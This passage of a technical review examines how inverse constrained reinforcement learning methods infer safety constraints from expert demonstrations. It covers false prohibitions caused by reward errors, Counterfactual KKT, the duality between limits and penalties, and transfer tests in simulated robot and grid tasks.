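If a path has a higher reward than the demonstration, it follows only that at least one of its states is forbidden. If the path crosses ten states of unknown status, this rules out just one of the 1,024 ways to label them, the one in which all ten are permitted. The algorithm therefore also samples paths that differ from a demonstration in only a few states. If changing a single state raises the reward, the new state must be forbidden.

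When its assumptions hold, the rule can greatly narrow the possible constraints. A grid of 5 by 5 cells has more than 33 million possible sets of forbidden cells. In one example, four demonstrations reduced these to 256, because the expert can't have entered a forbidden cell. Also considering the higher-reward paths that the expert didn't take reduced them to three.

### How an error in the reward creates a prohibition

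Suppose the expert chooses a path with a true reward of 10 over an alternative with a true reward of 9. The alternative crosses gravel, which the expert dislikes enough to lower its reward by 2. The learned reward ignores gravel, so it scores the expert's path correctly at 10 but the alternative at 11. Because the alternative scores higher than the expert's path, the rule implies that it breaks a constraint, and the learner forbids a permitted path that the expert merely liked less.

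To see when this happens, let $R(\xi)$ be the true reward of the expert's path $\xi$, $R(\xi')$ the true reward of a permitted alternative $\xi'$, and $E$ the learned reward minus the true one. The learner wrongly flags the alternative when

$$E(\xi')-E(\xi)\;>\;R(\xi)-R(\xi').$$

In the gravel example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. An error that raises every path's score equally does no harm, because it cancels on the left side.

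Alternatives close to the expert's choice are the easiest to forbid by mistake, because the right side is then nearly zero. For example, an expert who chooses a number $x$, earns $-(x-1)^2$ and faces no limit will pick 1. If the learner estimates the target as 1.1, every $x$ between 1 and 1.2 seems better than the expert's choice, so the learner forbids them all. A smaller error in the target shrinks this wrongly forbidden region but never removes it.

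Searching for better paths makes the problem worse, because the search favours paths that the learned reward overrates. If 1,000 permitted alternatives are each worth 1 less than the expert's path, and the comparison errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, about 23 will seem better than the expert's path. The learner uses those 23 as evidence of constraints and discards the other 977, which it ranked correctly.

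A joint learner with a flexible reward can avoid this error by learning a reward under which the expert's path scores highest, so it needs no constraint to explain why the expert avoided other paths. The error is more likely when the reward is too simple, as in the gravel example.

### Experts who miss the best path

Even a learner that knows the true reward will wrongly forbid permitted paths if the expert could have done better. One remedy, used by Chou and colleagues, is to assume that a demonstration costs at most $1+\delta$ times as much as the best permitted path. If a demonstration costs 12 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the best permitted path costs at least 10, so only paths that cost less than 10 must break a constraint. A large $\delta$ allows for worse demonstrations but leaves few paths to learn from.

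They also tried replacing the strict cut-off with probabilities. People steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. The learner treated any path with a cost below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell linearly from 1 to 0. The learned map had the largest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some labels would be wrong.

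*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) also uses a margin. From a better path, its learner mainly picks out the states that lie farther than a chosen distance from anything the expert did, and trains a neural network to separate these from the demonstrated states. It doesn't treat every state on the path as forbidden, because most of them may be legal.

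Their formula for the margin seems to work only when rewards are positive. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a goal without hitting tall cylinders, the reward was minus the length of the path and the margin was 3%. With a negative reward, the printed formula accepts paths up to 3% longer than the demonstration as evidence of a violation. (Their code may handle this differently.)

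In that task, two versions of the learner found 94.2% and 99.9% of the forbidden region on average. But only 47.6% and 42.1% of the space they marked as forbidden was actually forbidden, so more than half was permitted. The robots broke the true constraint in fewer than 1% of steps, but this low rate doesn't show how much permitted space the learner had wrongly marked as forbidden.

An expert can also act sensibly on incomplete information. Suppose a rescuer enters a corridor, finds it blocked, turns back and leaves through a hall. Going straight through the hall would have been shorter, so by the rule this direct route must break a constraint. But the rescuer walked every metre of it safely in the recording. An algorithm can find no solution if it requires the direct route to break a constraint and every recorded step to be safe.

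Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*, replace the rule with a weaker assumption that the expert always follows the path that looks shortest given what it has seen so far. The learner looks for arrangements of obstacles that would explain each of the expert's turns, given what the expert had seen by that point. A new path is possibly safe if at least one of these arrangements leaves it clear, and certainly unsafe if the learner can prove that none does. The method requires knowing where the expert gathered new information, and it covers only a point moving on a plane among obstacles made of straight segments.

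Sometimes the expert's body or vehicle rules out a better path. A lorry at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall blocks the road, no safe recording can show the lorry 30 metres from the wall at that speed, because a crash would then be unavoidable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. A *backward reachable tube* is the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, including the failure states themselves.

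They prove that an expert who avoids only the wall behaves exactly like one who avoids the whole tube, so safe demonstrations don't show which one the expert is avoiding. They also prove that constraint learning recovers the tube, given exact optimisation and a maximum-entropy expert. The tube depends on the vehicle. A car with brakes twice as strong stops in 20 metres and could safely be 30 metres from the wall, but a constraint learned from the lorry would forbid it.

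### Counterfactual KKT

Counterfactual KKT, the method that Zhouyu Zhang, Glen Chou and Chih-Yuan Chiu describe in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026), applies the rule without any recording of unsafe behaviour. The learner receives safe demonstrations and the true reward. It represents the constraint as a neural network $\hat c$, which should be positive for forbidden states. The method applies the rule in five steps:

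1. Train a second network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration and make 64 altered copies of the actions by adding random noise.
3. Predict where each altered sequence leads from the same starting state. Run the expert's own actions through the same model, so that the comparison is fair.
4. Score every sequence, including an estimate of what will happen after it ends.
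5. Keep the altered sequences that score higher than the expert's, and train $\hat c$ until its average over each of them exceeds a positive margin.

The score in step 4 is

$$\hat J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(x_h,u_h)+\gamma^H\hat V(x_H),$$

where $x_h$ and $u_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $H$ is 24, and $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come from the final state. The learner trains $\hat V$ on the rewards that the expert went on to collect. Without this correction, a robot that lunged forward and fell at step 25 could beat an expert that walked steadily.

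The correction also keeps reward shaping from affecting the comparison. Shaping changes the reward collected in the window by an amount that depends on the final state, but the resulting change in that state's value cancels this exactly. This works over a long horizon, provided $\hat V$ comes from the same shaped reward.

A further loss applies KKT-style conditions to the demonstrations. It penalises $\hat c$ for forbidding anything the expert did, for violating stationarity or complementary slackness, and for placing the expert far from the constraint boundary. Zhang, Chou and Chiu check stationarity one step at a time and drop the links between steps, because training with the full conditions was unstable.

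### The lemma and its assumptions

A lemma about ideal conditions justifies the method. Suppose the learner has the true reward and dynamics, $\hat V$ equals the value of the best permitted continuation (minus infinity if there is none), and the expert is globally optimal. Then any sequence that scores higher than the expert's must break the constraint at least once.

The proof is by contradiction. If a higher-scoring sequence broke no constraint, the expert could have followed it and then taken the best permitted continuation. That path would earn more than the expert's did, which contradicts the assumption that the expert was optimal.

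Global optimality is a stronger assumption than the local optimality behind the KKT conditions. Zhang, Chou and Chiu don't expect the lemma's assumptions to hold exactly, so they checked the selected sequences against the true constraint in five simulated robot tasks. In three tasks, every selected sequence violated it. In the other two, 92.2% and 95.3% did, so 7.8% and 4.7% of the sequences that seemed better were legal, even though the learner had the true reward.

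The lemma shows only that some step breaks the constraint, but the training raises the average of $\hat c$ over the whole sequence. Depending on the task, between 75% and 100% of the states in the selected sequences were truly forbidden. In one task, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah must not go more than three units backwards. After the first step, none of its selected sequences had broken this rule, and at the last step 83% were breaking it. The training therefore pushes the network to forbid some legal states in these sequences.

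### Results with the true reward

The main baseline is ICSDICE, which Quan and others published in 2024. It uses a similar rule but looks for higher-reward behaviour in an extra dataset that may contain violations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu first compared the methods in four simulated mazes, scoring each by the intersection over union of the learned and true forbidden areas. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE. In the maze whose only obstacle is a disc, the scores were 0.815 and 0.428.

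This test mainly measures whether a method puts the forbidden area in the right place. For each method, the researchers counted the 15% of positions with the highest constraint scores as forbidden, so every method marked about the same area. The overlap therefore doesn't measure whether a method would have forbidden too much without the 15% cutoff.

They also planned routes using the learned maps. The share of steps inside the true forbidden area fell from 14–21% with ICSDICE to 4–9% with Counterfactual KKT.

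The larger tests used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each task, a robot earns reward mainly for moving and is subject to a hidden constraint, such as a speed limit. The researchers took a fixed dataset, removed every transition that the learned constraint forbade, and trained an agent on the rest. They then counted the steps in which the agent broke the true constraint. Compared with ICSDICE, Counterfactual KKT reduced the average number of violations in all five tasks, by 35% to 97%. It earned more reward in two tasks and less in three.

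The dataset also shows how strict the learned constraints were. The table gives the percentage of transitions that are truly permitted and the percentage that each version of the learner permitted.

| Task and hidden constraint | Truly permitted | Better sequences only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint-speed limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
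| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, limit on going backwards | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

A learner that used only the better sequences forbade everything, because nothing in its training limited how much it could forbid. A learner that used only the KKT conditions was too permissive in four of the five tasks. The full method did better, but it was too strict in every task. Even if every transition it permitted was legal, it must have rejected at least 12% of the legal transitions in the Ant speed-limit task and at least 47% in the Hopper task.

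A simpler test suggests that an imperfect expert can have the same effect. Zhang, Chou and Chiu gave a learner the rule that a robot must not go back beyond some point, and used it to estimate that point from one demonstration. This learner used the KKT conditions with learned dynamics, without the altered sequences. The true limit was −3. The learner estimated −2.98 for HalfCheetah but −2.05 for the Ant, so it forbade almost a full unit of permitted ground for the Ant. The Ant's demonstrations also fitted the KKT conditions less well, which suggests that the expert was further from optimal.

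### Results with an imperfect reward

All these results depend on the true reward. Zhang, Chou and Chiu also tested neural networks that approximate it. One network learned to match the true reward values, and another also learned to match the true *gradients*, meaning how quickly the reward changes with the state or action. The table gives the average number of violating steps per 1,000, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

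| Task | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT, true reward | Network fitted to values | Network fitted to values and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 87.5 ± 117.0 | 2.8 ± 0.9 | 7.1 ± 13.8 | 2.3 ± 0.5 |
| Ant, joint speed | 82.3 ± 56.1 | 15.3 ± 4.2 | 89.4 ± 40.2 | 67.0 ± 19.4 |
| Hopper | 110.6 ± 26.6 | 17.6 ± 21.2 | 65.1 ± 26.9 | 37.3 ± 30.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 83.0 ± 58.9 | 54.3 ± 48.9 | 133.5 ± 32.7 | 51.1 ± 33.9 |
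| Walker | 170.1 ± 106.9 | 74.3 ± 56.3 | 138.0 ± 76.4 | 100.2 ± 76.5 |

With the network fitted only to reward values, average violations were roughly two to six times as high as with the true reward. In two tasks they were also higher than with ICSDICE. Matching the gradients lowered the average in every task. It removed the whole increase in the Ant speed-limit and HalfCheetah tasks, but in the joint-speed task violations stayed more than four times as high as with the true reward. The spreads are wide, particularly for Walker, where they far exceed the difference in average violations between the true reward and the gradient-matched network.

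Gradients matter because the stationarity condition uses them directly. A network can predict every reward accurately and still get the gradients wrong. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(100x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1. The choice between nearby paths also depends on these slopes, so small oscillations in the learned reward can make a slightly altered path look better than the expert's.

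Both networks learned from true reward labels, so the test doesn't show what happens when the learner has to infer the reward from demonstrations. An inferred reward could contain errors that a network trained on true labels would not make, such as leaving out the gravel. The gradient-matching remedy would not be available, because it needs the true gradients. Demonstrations can't supply them, since shaping changes the gradients without changing the expert's behaviour. The stationarity loss is sensitive to these gradient changes because it treats each step separately.

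### What a false prohibition costs

The harm from a false prohibition depends on the new task. If no permitted route is left, the robot stops, as it did at the marked zone. If only a longer route is left, the robot takes a needless detour.

Counting violations doesn't reveal this kind of failure, because an agent that barely moves looks perfectly safe by that measure. In the HalfCheetah task, the agent whose constraint came only from better sequences never broke the true rule, but its average reward was −3. With the full method, the agent broke the rule in 54.3 steps per 1,000 and received a reward of 2,338.

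Checking that the agent imitates the expert doesn't help much either. Gaurav and colleagues explain that an ideal version of their method converges to the expert's behaviour because it eventually makes every other policy infeasible. An agent can therefore match the expert perfectly under a constraint that forbids many things the expert was free to do.

### Why a misplaced constraint can be unsafe

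A misplaced constraint can also allow real violations, because the learner may leave the actual hazard unmarked. One forbidden state is enough to explain why the expert avoided a better path. If the learner marks the wrong state, that path no longer provides evidence for the right one.

The 5-by-5 grid shows how this can happen even when the learner is given the true cost. The three remaining explanations differed in which of two cells they forbade. Every lower-cost path that crossed one of these cells also crossed the other, so at least one had to be forbidden, but the learner could not determine which. If it forbids only one and picks the wrong one, a robot on a new task will avoid a harmless cell and may drive through the dangerous one.

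The imperfect-reward test suggests that both problems can occur together. With the network fitted to reward values, agents in the Ant joint-speed and Hopper tasks broke the true constraint more often and earned less on average than with the true reward. A constraint that was only too strict would explain the lower reward but not the extra violations. The differences in reward are smaller than the spread between runs, so this is only weak evidence that the constraint was in the wrong place.

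A constraint learned from one machine can also put the boundary in the wrong place for another. If a learner watches the car with strong brakes, it may infer that driving at 20 metres per second is safe 30 metres from the wall. The same constraint would let the lorry, which needs 40 metres to stop, get too close to avoid hitting the wall.

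## When a prohibition is learned as a preference

Plain IRL has no separate way to represent a rule. If the expert obeyed one, the learner can only represent it as a loss of reward, like the penalty that explained the detour round the marked zone. The resulting agent may still copy the expert perfectly in the demonstrated task, but it can fail in other tasks because the penalty is right only for that one. A result from optimisation theory called *duality* explains both outcomes.

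### How a limit turns into a price

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total constraint cost. The expert maximises $J_r$ while keeping $J_c$ within a budget $\epsilon$. Suppose we remove the limit and instead charge a price $\lambda$ for each unit of constraint cost above the budget, with a refund at the same rate for each unit left unused. The agent's score is now

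$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\epsilon\big).$$

A policy within the budget never loses from this change, since it pays nothing and may get a refund. So at any price, the best score over all policies is at least as high as the best reward within the budget. Duality means that at one particular price, $\lambda^*$, the two are equal:

$$\max_{\pi:\,J_c(\pi)\le\epsilon}J_r(\pi)\;=\;\max_{\pi}\,L(\pi,\lambda^*).$$

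With the multiplier $\lambda^*$ from earlier sections, no policy scores higher than the expert's, even if it breaks the limit. The term $\lambda^*\epsilon$ is the same for every policy, so the expert's policy also maximises the ordinary reward $r-\lambda^*c$. An IRL learner that can represent this reward can therefore explain the expert's behaviour without a constraint.

Santiago Paternain and others proved in 2019 that this works for constrained reinforcement learning if the reward and constraint cost are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the budget. Liu and colleagues point out that the limit is linear in the occupancy measure, which helps even though the problem isn't convex in the policy.

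A hard constraint doesn't meet the second condition, because no policy can have an average cost below zero. But if a task has finitely many states and actions, it follows from linear programming theory that a large enough finite penalty will keep a pure reward-maximiser out of the forbidden states in that task. A maximum-entropy agent would need an infinite penalty to stay out of them.

Duality guarantees that the expert's policy maximises the penalised reward, but other policies may maximise it too, and some of those may break the limit.

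### A budget of one quarter

At each step, a delivery robot can rush or wait. Rushing gives a reward of 1 and a constraint cost of 1, and waiting gives 0 for both. The average constraint cost may be at most 0.25, so the best permitted policy is to rush a quarter of the time.

The multiplier here is 1. With a smaller multiplier the robot always rushes, and with a larger one it never does. At exactly 1, the penalised reward is $1-1=0$ for rushing and 0 for waiting, so the robot is indifferent. Rushing a quarter of the time is then optimal, but so is rushing at every step, which has an average cost of 1, four times the budget. No multiplier makes rushing a quarter of the time the only optimal policy.

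The multiplier is 1 for every budget between 0 and 1, so the penalised reward is the same for all of these budgets. An agent trained on it has no incentive to stop at 0.25. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that IRL cannot guarantee safety when the expert was solving a CMDP.

An expert that prefers some randomness is no longer indifferent. A maximum-entropy expert at temperature 1 rushes a quarter of the time only if the penalised reward for rushing is $\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.75}\approx-1.10$, so the multiplier is 2.10. The table shows what happens if an unconstrained agent keeps this penalty when the task changes.

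| Change | Correct multiplier | Budget | Average cost with the old penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rushing earns 2 | 3.10 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Budget cut | 3.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Budget raised | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weak brakes | 4.39 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

With weak brakes, the robot still rushes one time in five when it chooses to wait. To stay within the budget, it can choose to rush only 6% of the time, and the old penalty is far too small to keep it to that rate. If the budget rises instead, the old penalty makes the robot needlessly cautious.

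### The case for dropping the multiplier

Knowing the reward ought to make the inverse problem easier, yet ICRL methods such as the one by Anwar and colleagues have to search for a constraint cost, a multiplier and a policy, each nested in the next. A post about this work, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, warns that the nested search may be harder than the IRL problem it was supposed to simplify. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the middle level is unnecessary. They write the ICRL problem as a game:

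$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\Big].$$

The bracket measures how far the expert $\pi_E$ outscores the agent $\pi$ under the penalised reward. The outer levels maximise this gap over the cost and the multiplier, while the agent minimises it.

The cost and the multiplier appear only as the product $\lambda c$, so the learner can learn the product directly if it can represent every non-negative multiple of each cost it can represent (the theorem's condition is that the costs form a *convex cone*). The three-level search does at least as well as the two-level one because it can set $\lambda=1$, and the two-level search does at least as well as the three-level one because $\lambda c$ is itself a cost the learner could have chosen. If, in addition, rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same fixed features and the set of policies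 is compact, any solution to the matching IRL problem also solves the ICRL problem.

This rules out the usual constraint network, whose output stays between 0 and 1. Hugessen and colleagues use an output with no upper bound and add a loss that penalizes assigning cost to anything the expert did. Their full version also estimates future reward and future cost separately, and periodically resets the last layer of the future-cost network.

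They tested this on five simulated MuJoCo robots, mostly with hidden limits on position, using five random seeds each. The learner received the true reward. They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation and the reward collected before the first violation. Averaged over the robots, even the basic IRL version had fewer violating episodes than an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method, and the difference was significant on three of the four summary statistics. The full version also collected significantly more reward on all four.

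IRL also did well with flawed demonstrations. In the HalfCheetah tests, 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's recordings violated the constraint. Both methods kept violations near zero. The full IRL version collected more reward at every level, though the difference was significant only at 20%.

The two methods also trained their agents with different reinforcement learning algorithms, which may explain part of the gap. The ICRL method performed poorly when Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt it with their own algorithm, and none of the six learning-rate settings they tried worked well for every robot. They therefore conclude that IRL can compete with ICRL, not that it is always better. Results also varied a lot between random seeds.

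All these tests scored agents on the demonstrated task, where a correctly sized penalty and a limit should give similar behaviour anyway.

### The case for learning a constraint

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares how well the results of ICRL and *inverse reward correction* transfer to a new task. Inverse reward correction takes the known reward $r$ and learns a correction $\Delta r$ that makes the expert's policy optimal for $r+\Delta r$. In a new task, the agent adds the same correction to the new reward.

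Correction seems to need less data. Yue and colleagues consider a learner that can pick any state and action, see where the action leads, and see what the expert would do in that state. It must estimate the whole set of corrections, or of constraint costs, that fit the expert. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, a discount factor $\gamma$, a maximum reward $R_{\max}$ and a target accuracy $\varepsilon$, the number of samples is at most, up to logarithmic factors,

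$$\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for correction},\qquad \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for ICRL}.$$

The ICRL bound is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 at the discount of 0.7 used in the grid experiments and 10,000 at 0.99. The factor $\sigma$ widens the gap further when some action is only slightly better or worse than the expert's. ICRL has to identify which actions would have earned more than the expert's, since only those must be forbidden, and this is hard when the difference is small. Correction doesn't have to identify them, because it can make the expert's actions the best. Both formulas are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that ICRL needs more samples, though it did learn more slowly in the experiments.

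The transfer problem shows up in a grid two cells wide and five cells tall. The robot starts at the bottom of the left column, the goal at the top of that column is worth 10, and the middle cell of the column is forbidden. With a discount of 0.7, Yue and colleagues compare the robot's two options just below the forbidden cell:

- **Going up**, through the forbidden cell, is worth $0.7\times7=4.9$.
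- **Going right**, round the forbidden cell, is worth $0.7\times3.43\approx2.40$.

Any correction below about −2.50 on the forbidden cell therefore explains the detour. They choose −3, which makes going up worth 1.9. When they double the goal's reward and make some moves unreliable, going up is worth $0.7\times14-3=6.8$ and going right about 4.05, so the robot enters the forbidden cell.

Doubling the reward would have been enough by itself, because going right would then be worth 4.80, still less than 6.8. The smallest penalty that works doubles with the reward, from 2.50 to 5.00, as the duality argument predicts. But a correction of −6 would have fitted the original demonstrations just as well and still worked after the reward doubled.

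Yue and colleagues' theorem about unsafe transfer has the same form. It applies to hard constraints and gives conditions under which a particular correction fails. In the old task, the expert's action beats the forbidden action by some margin. If moving to the new task shifts the comparison towards the forbidden action by more than that margin, and the forbidden action also beats every other option, the agent takes it. The theorem shows that whether a correction fails depends on its size, not that every correction fails. The demonstrations set only a minimum for that size.

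With ICRL, the learned constraint provably prevents a forbidden action in a new task if that action would earn more than the expert's behaviour in both the old task and the new one. This holds however much the reward increases.

The guarantee leaves out constraints that were inactive in the old task, even if the new reward makes the forbidden actions attractive.

A separate theorem bounds how much reward an agent loses by using the learned cost under new dynamics. It assumes that the true constraint stays the same, that every permitted state is visited with some minimum frequency, and that the learned cost works well with the new reward under the old dynamics. The bound loosens as the dynamics change more and as the error in the cost grows.

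### Tests of transfer

Yue and colleagues ran both methods in four 7-by-7 grids with hard constraints. In the new tasks, the rate of random moves rose from 5% to 10%, and the goal's reward rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 across the four grids. The correction method learned faster in the original grids. In the new tasks, agents using the learned correction entered forbidden cells. Agents using ICRL's constraint cost stopped entering them as learning progressed, and their reward approached the expert's.

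A fifteenfold increase in reward is a severe test for any penalty, but the correction also failed after smaller increases in another experiment. Yue and colleagues used the first grid with a soft constraint (a budget of 0.015) and changed only the goal's reward. The correction was safe at rewards of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 but unsafe at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. ICRL's cost was safe at all six.

Another test used the HalfCheetah task with its usual limit on going backwards. The new version had 10% higher rewards and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the robot's observations. The correction method again broke the rule after transfer, while ICRL's cost transferred better. The experiment doesn't show whether the higher rewards or the noise was responsible. It used only three seeds, and the correction method was the basic version of the 2024 IRL method, without the later improvements.

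Soft constraints can fail after transfer even if the learner uses ICRL. Yue and colleagues return to the narrow grid and give the middle cell a true cost of 1. The budget is 0.8 after dividing out the discounting, so going straight up is forbidden. A learned cost of 0.85 also forbids it and so explains the expert's behavior equally well. But if the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time, the learned expected cost is $0.9\times0.85=0.765$, which is within the budget, while the true expected cost is 0.9. The agent therefore goes up and breaks the constraint. A learned soft constraint is protected from changes in reward, but an error in its scale can still lead to violations when the dynamics change.

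Their theory for soft constraints also assumes that the expert's policy is deterministic, so it doesn't cover the delivery robot, which has to mix rushing and waiting to use its budget.

### What the two papers disagree about

Hugessen and colleagues claim that using IRL loses nothing in transfer. They propose taking the learned function out of the reward and imposing it as a constraint in the new task, with a newly computed multiplier. Yue and colleagues instead keep the correction in the reward at its old size, which is why the claim only seems to contradict the results from 2025. As a constraint, the −3 in the narrow grid would become a mark on a cell that the agent must not enter, so doubling the goal's reward would no longer matter.

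So the transfer tests are good evidence against reusing a fixed penalty, but they don't test the procedure recommended by Hugessen and colleagues, who didn't run transfer tests either. The claim that nothing is lost therefore rests on the theorem.

Turning a learned penalty back into a constraint has at least two practical obstacles. A multiplier can't be recomputed without a budget, and IRL determines the learned cost only up to a scale factor. If the learned cost of rushing is 2 instead of 1, a budget of 0.25 allows the delivery robot to rush only one time in eight instead of one in four. A hard constraint avoids the scaling problem because a budget of zero means the same at any scale, but a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero for everything permitted.

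The other obstacle is that a penalty can be too broad without affecting behaviour. Yue and colleagues' definition allows a correction to lower the value of any action the expert never took, including permitted actions that were simply worse. This changes nothing in the old task when the correction is used as a penalty, but as a hard constraint it would forbid those actions in every later task. The loss that Hugessen and colleagues add doesn't prevent this, since it protects only the actions the expert took.

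### Without a known reward

In both papers, the learner starts with the true task reward, which lets it isolate the correction or the cost. Plain IRL returns only the total, $r-\lambda c$. Yue and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to transfer this total to a task with a different reward, because the total still includes the old reward. They introduced reward correction partly for that reason.

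A joint learner has the same difficulty. Suppose it watches the maximum-entropy delivery robot and infers that rushing has a total reward of −1.10. It still has to divide this total into a task reward and a penalty, and many divisions fit. The table compares three of them after the owner changes the task reward for rushing to 2. The last column follows Hugessen and colleagues' proposal and assumes that the learner knows the scale of the cost and takes the expert's average cost of 0.25 as the budget.

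| Inferred reward for rushing | Inferred penalty | Share of rushing, penalty kept | Share of rushing, multiplier recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 48% | 25% |
| 3 | 4.10 | 11% | 25% |
| −1.10 | none | 88% | 88% |

Recomputing the multiplier corrects a penalty of the wrong size, but it can't help if the learner inferred that the expert simply disliked rushing, because then there is no constraint to impose. The limit was learned as part of the old reward, so the agent loses it when it discards that reward.

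A joint learner doesn't have a known reward, so it also can't directly use ICRL's test for which actions to forbid. ICRL's advantage in the transfer tests therefore doesn't automatically extend to joint learning.

### When a penalty is the right answer

Some experts would break a rule for a good enough reason. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) give the example of exceeding the speed limit in an emergency. Their method learns "soft constraints", each of which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward when the agent violates it. The method has no budget, so in this report's terms these are penalties.

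Their method again starts from a known reward. It represents the penalties as weights on features and uses maximum-entropy IRL to adjust them until the model's use of each feature matches the demonstrations. Because the known reward stays fixed, the penalties are in its units, so the learner can express the penalty for a violation as a number of extra steps.

Tests of the method used 9-by-9 grids in which a straight move subtracted 4 from the reward, reaching the goal added 10 and each violation subtracted 50. The penalties could apply to cells, directions of movement or colours. False and missed penalties both became rarer with more demonstrations, even though 10% of moves went wrong at random.

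To compare the method with the one by Scobee and Sastry, which finds prohibitions, Glazier and colleagues turn each penalty $w$ into a probability that the behaviour is forbidden:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-\sigma)/\sigma}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much rewards vary across the grid. With a threshold of 0.6, the method did better than Scobee and Sastry's when demonstrations were scarce and about equally well otherwise. But the formula only measures how large a penalty is compared with other rewards. The threshold corresponds to a penalty of about $1.4\sigma$, and an expert could have a penalty larger than that and still pay it in an emergency.

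Glazier and colleagues then trained one policy on the known reward alone and another with the learned penalties added, and looked for a human-like way to combine them. Averaging the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action is the obvious method, but it can't reproduce a well-known human tendency to prefer a compromise. Suppose one policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the other gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average leaves the middle action at 1/3, and at least one of the other two is at least as likely.

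They instead used a psychological model of choice in which attention switches between the two policies while preferences build up. Across 100 random grids, this model produced shorter paths, lower total penalties and fewer violations than averaging.

These results show that a learner can recover penalties and use them to make trade-offs, but they are little evidence of how people trade safety against other goals. A computer generated all the demonstrations by solving the grids with the true penalties, and experiments with people were only planned. The grids also offered few reasons to break a rule. A penalty of 50 equals more than 12 straight moves, so an agent would break a rule only to avoid a very long detour.

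If the expert's limit is a penalty, the behaviour that counted as failure in the 2025 tests can be correct. An expert who would cross a cell for a reward of 15 but not for 1 should cross when the goal's reward rises to 15, and an agent with a hard constraint would wrongly refuse. Yue and colleagues could call the crossing unsafe because they had forbidden the cell themselves. Scobee and Sastry give the requirement that a car must not hit pedestrians as an example where a hard constraint is more natural than a penalty. An emergency can justify breaking a speed limit, but a recording of ordinary driving doesn't show how urgent the trip would have to be.

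## Separating the two by using several tasks

A recording of one expert rarely shows whether a detour reflects a rule or a personal preference. Recordings of several people with different aims can show more, because they must all follow a rule but may not share a preference. Suppose ten workers cross a warehouse on different errands, and each one's shortest route leads through the marked zone. If a rule bars them from the zone, all ten will go around it. If there is no rule, but half of all workers dislike the zone enough to avoid it and each chooses independently, all ten will go around it in only one of 1,024 cases.

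Multi-task methods build on this argument by assuming that rewards differ between tasks or experts while the limits stay the same. Shared features of the behaviour are therefore evidence of the limits.

### What different rewards reveal

The earlier expert chooses between two actions at temperature 1 and may use action 2 at most three quarters of the time. Two more experts have the same limit. The three experts' reward gaps in favour of action 2 are 1, 2 and 5, and the learner knows these gaps. The table compares what the experts do under the limit with what they would do if there were instead a penalty of 0.90 on action 2. This penalty explains the behaviour of the expert with a gap of 2.

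| Reward gap | Observed share of action 2 | Share under a penalty of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 75% | 98% |

The other two experts would need penalties of 0 and 3.90. One limit fits all three experts, but no single penalty does, so the learner can now distinguish a limit from a penalty.

Lindner and colleagues prove that a shared penalty may not exist even when the learner knows every reward. Their example has two actions, each limited to half of the time, so every expert has to split evenly. One expert values the actions equally, and the other values action 2 more by 1. Without the limits, an even split is optimal only if both actions have the same reward after the penalty. The first expert therefore needs equal penalties on both actions, while the second needs the penalty on action 2 to be larger by 1.

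The evidence is weaker when the learner doesn't know the rewards. In the table, it could infer gaps of 1, 1.10 and 1.10 and no limit. The only hint of a limit is that two experts chose exactly the same share. If thirty of fifty experts stopped at 75% and nobody went higher, a limit would be the more natural explanation, but only if we believe people's tastes vary too much for that many to choose the same share without one.

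### When the argument fails

The calculation for the ten workers assumed that they chose independently. If the zone is draughty and everyone hates the cold, or if one instructor taught all ten to go round it, their ten choices give little more evidence than one. Adding workers with the same habit doesn't help, because the learner needs someone who lacks the habit but would still obey the rule.

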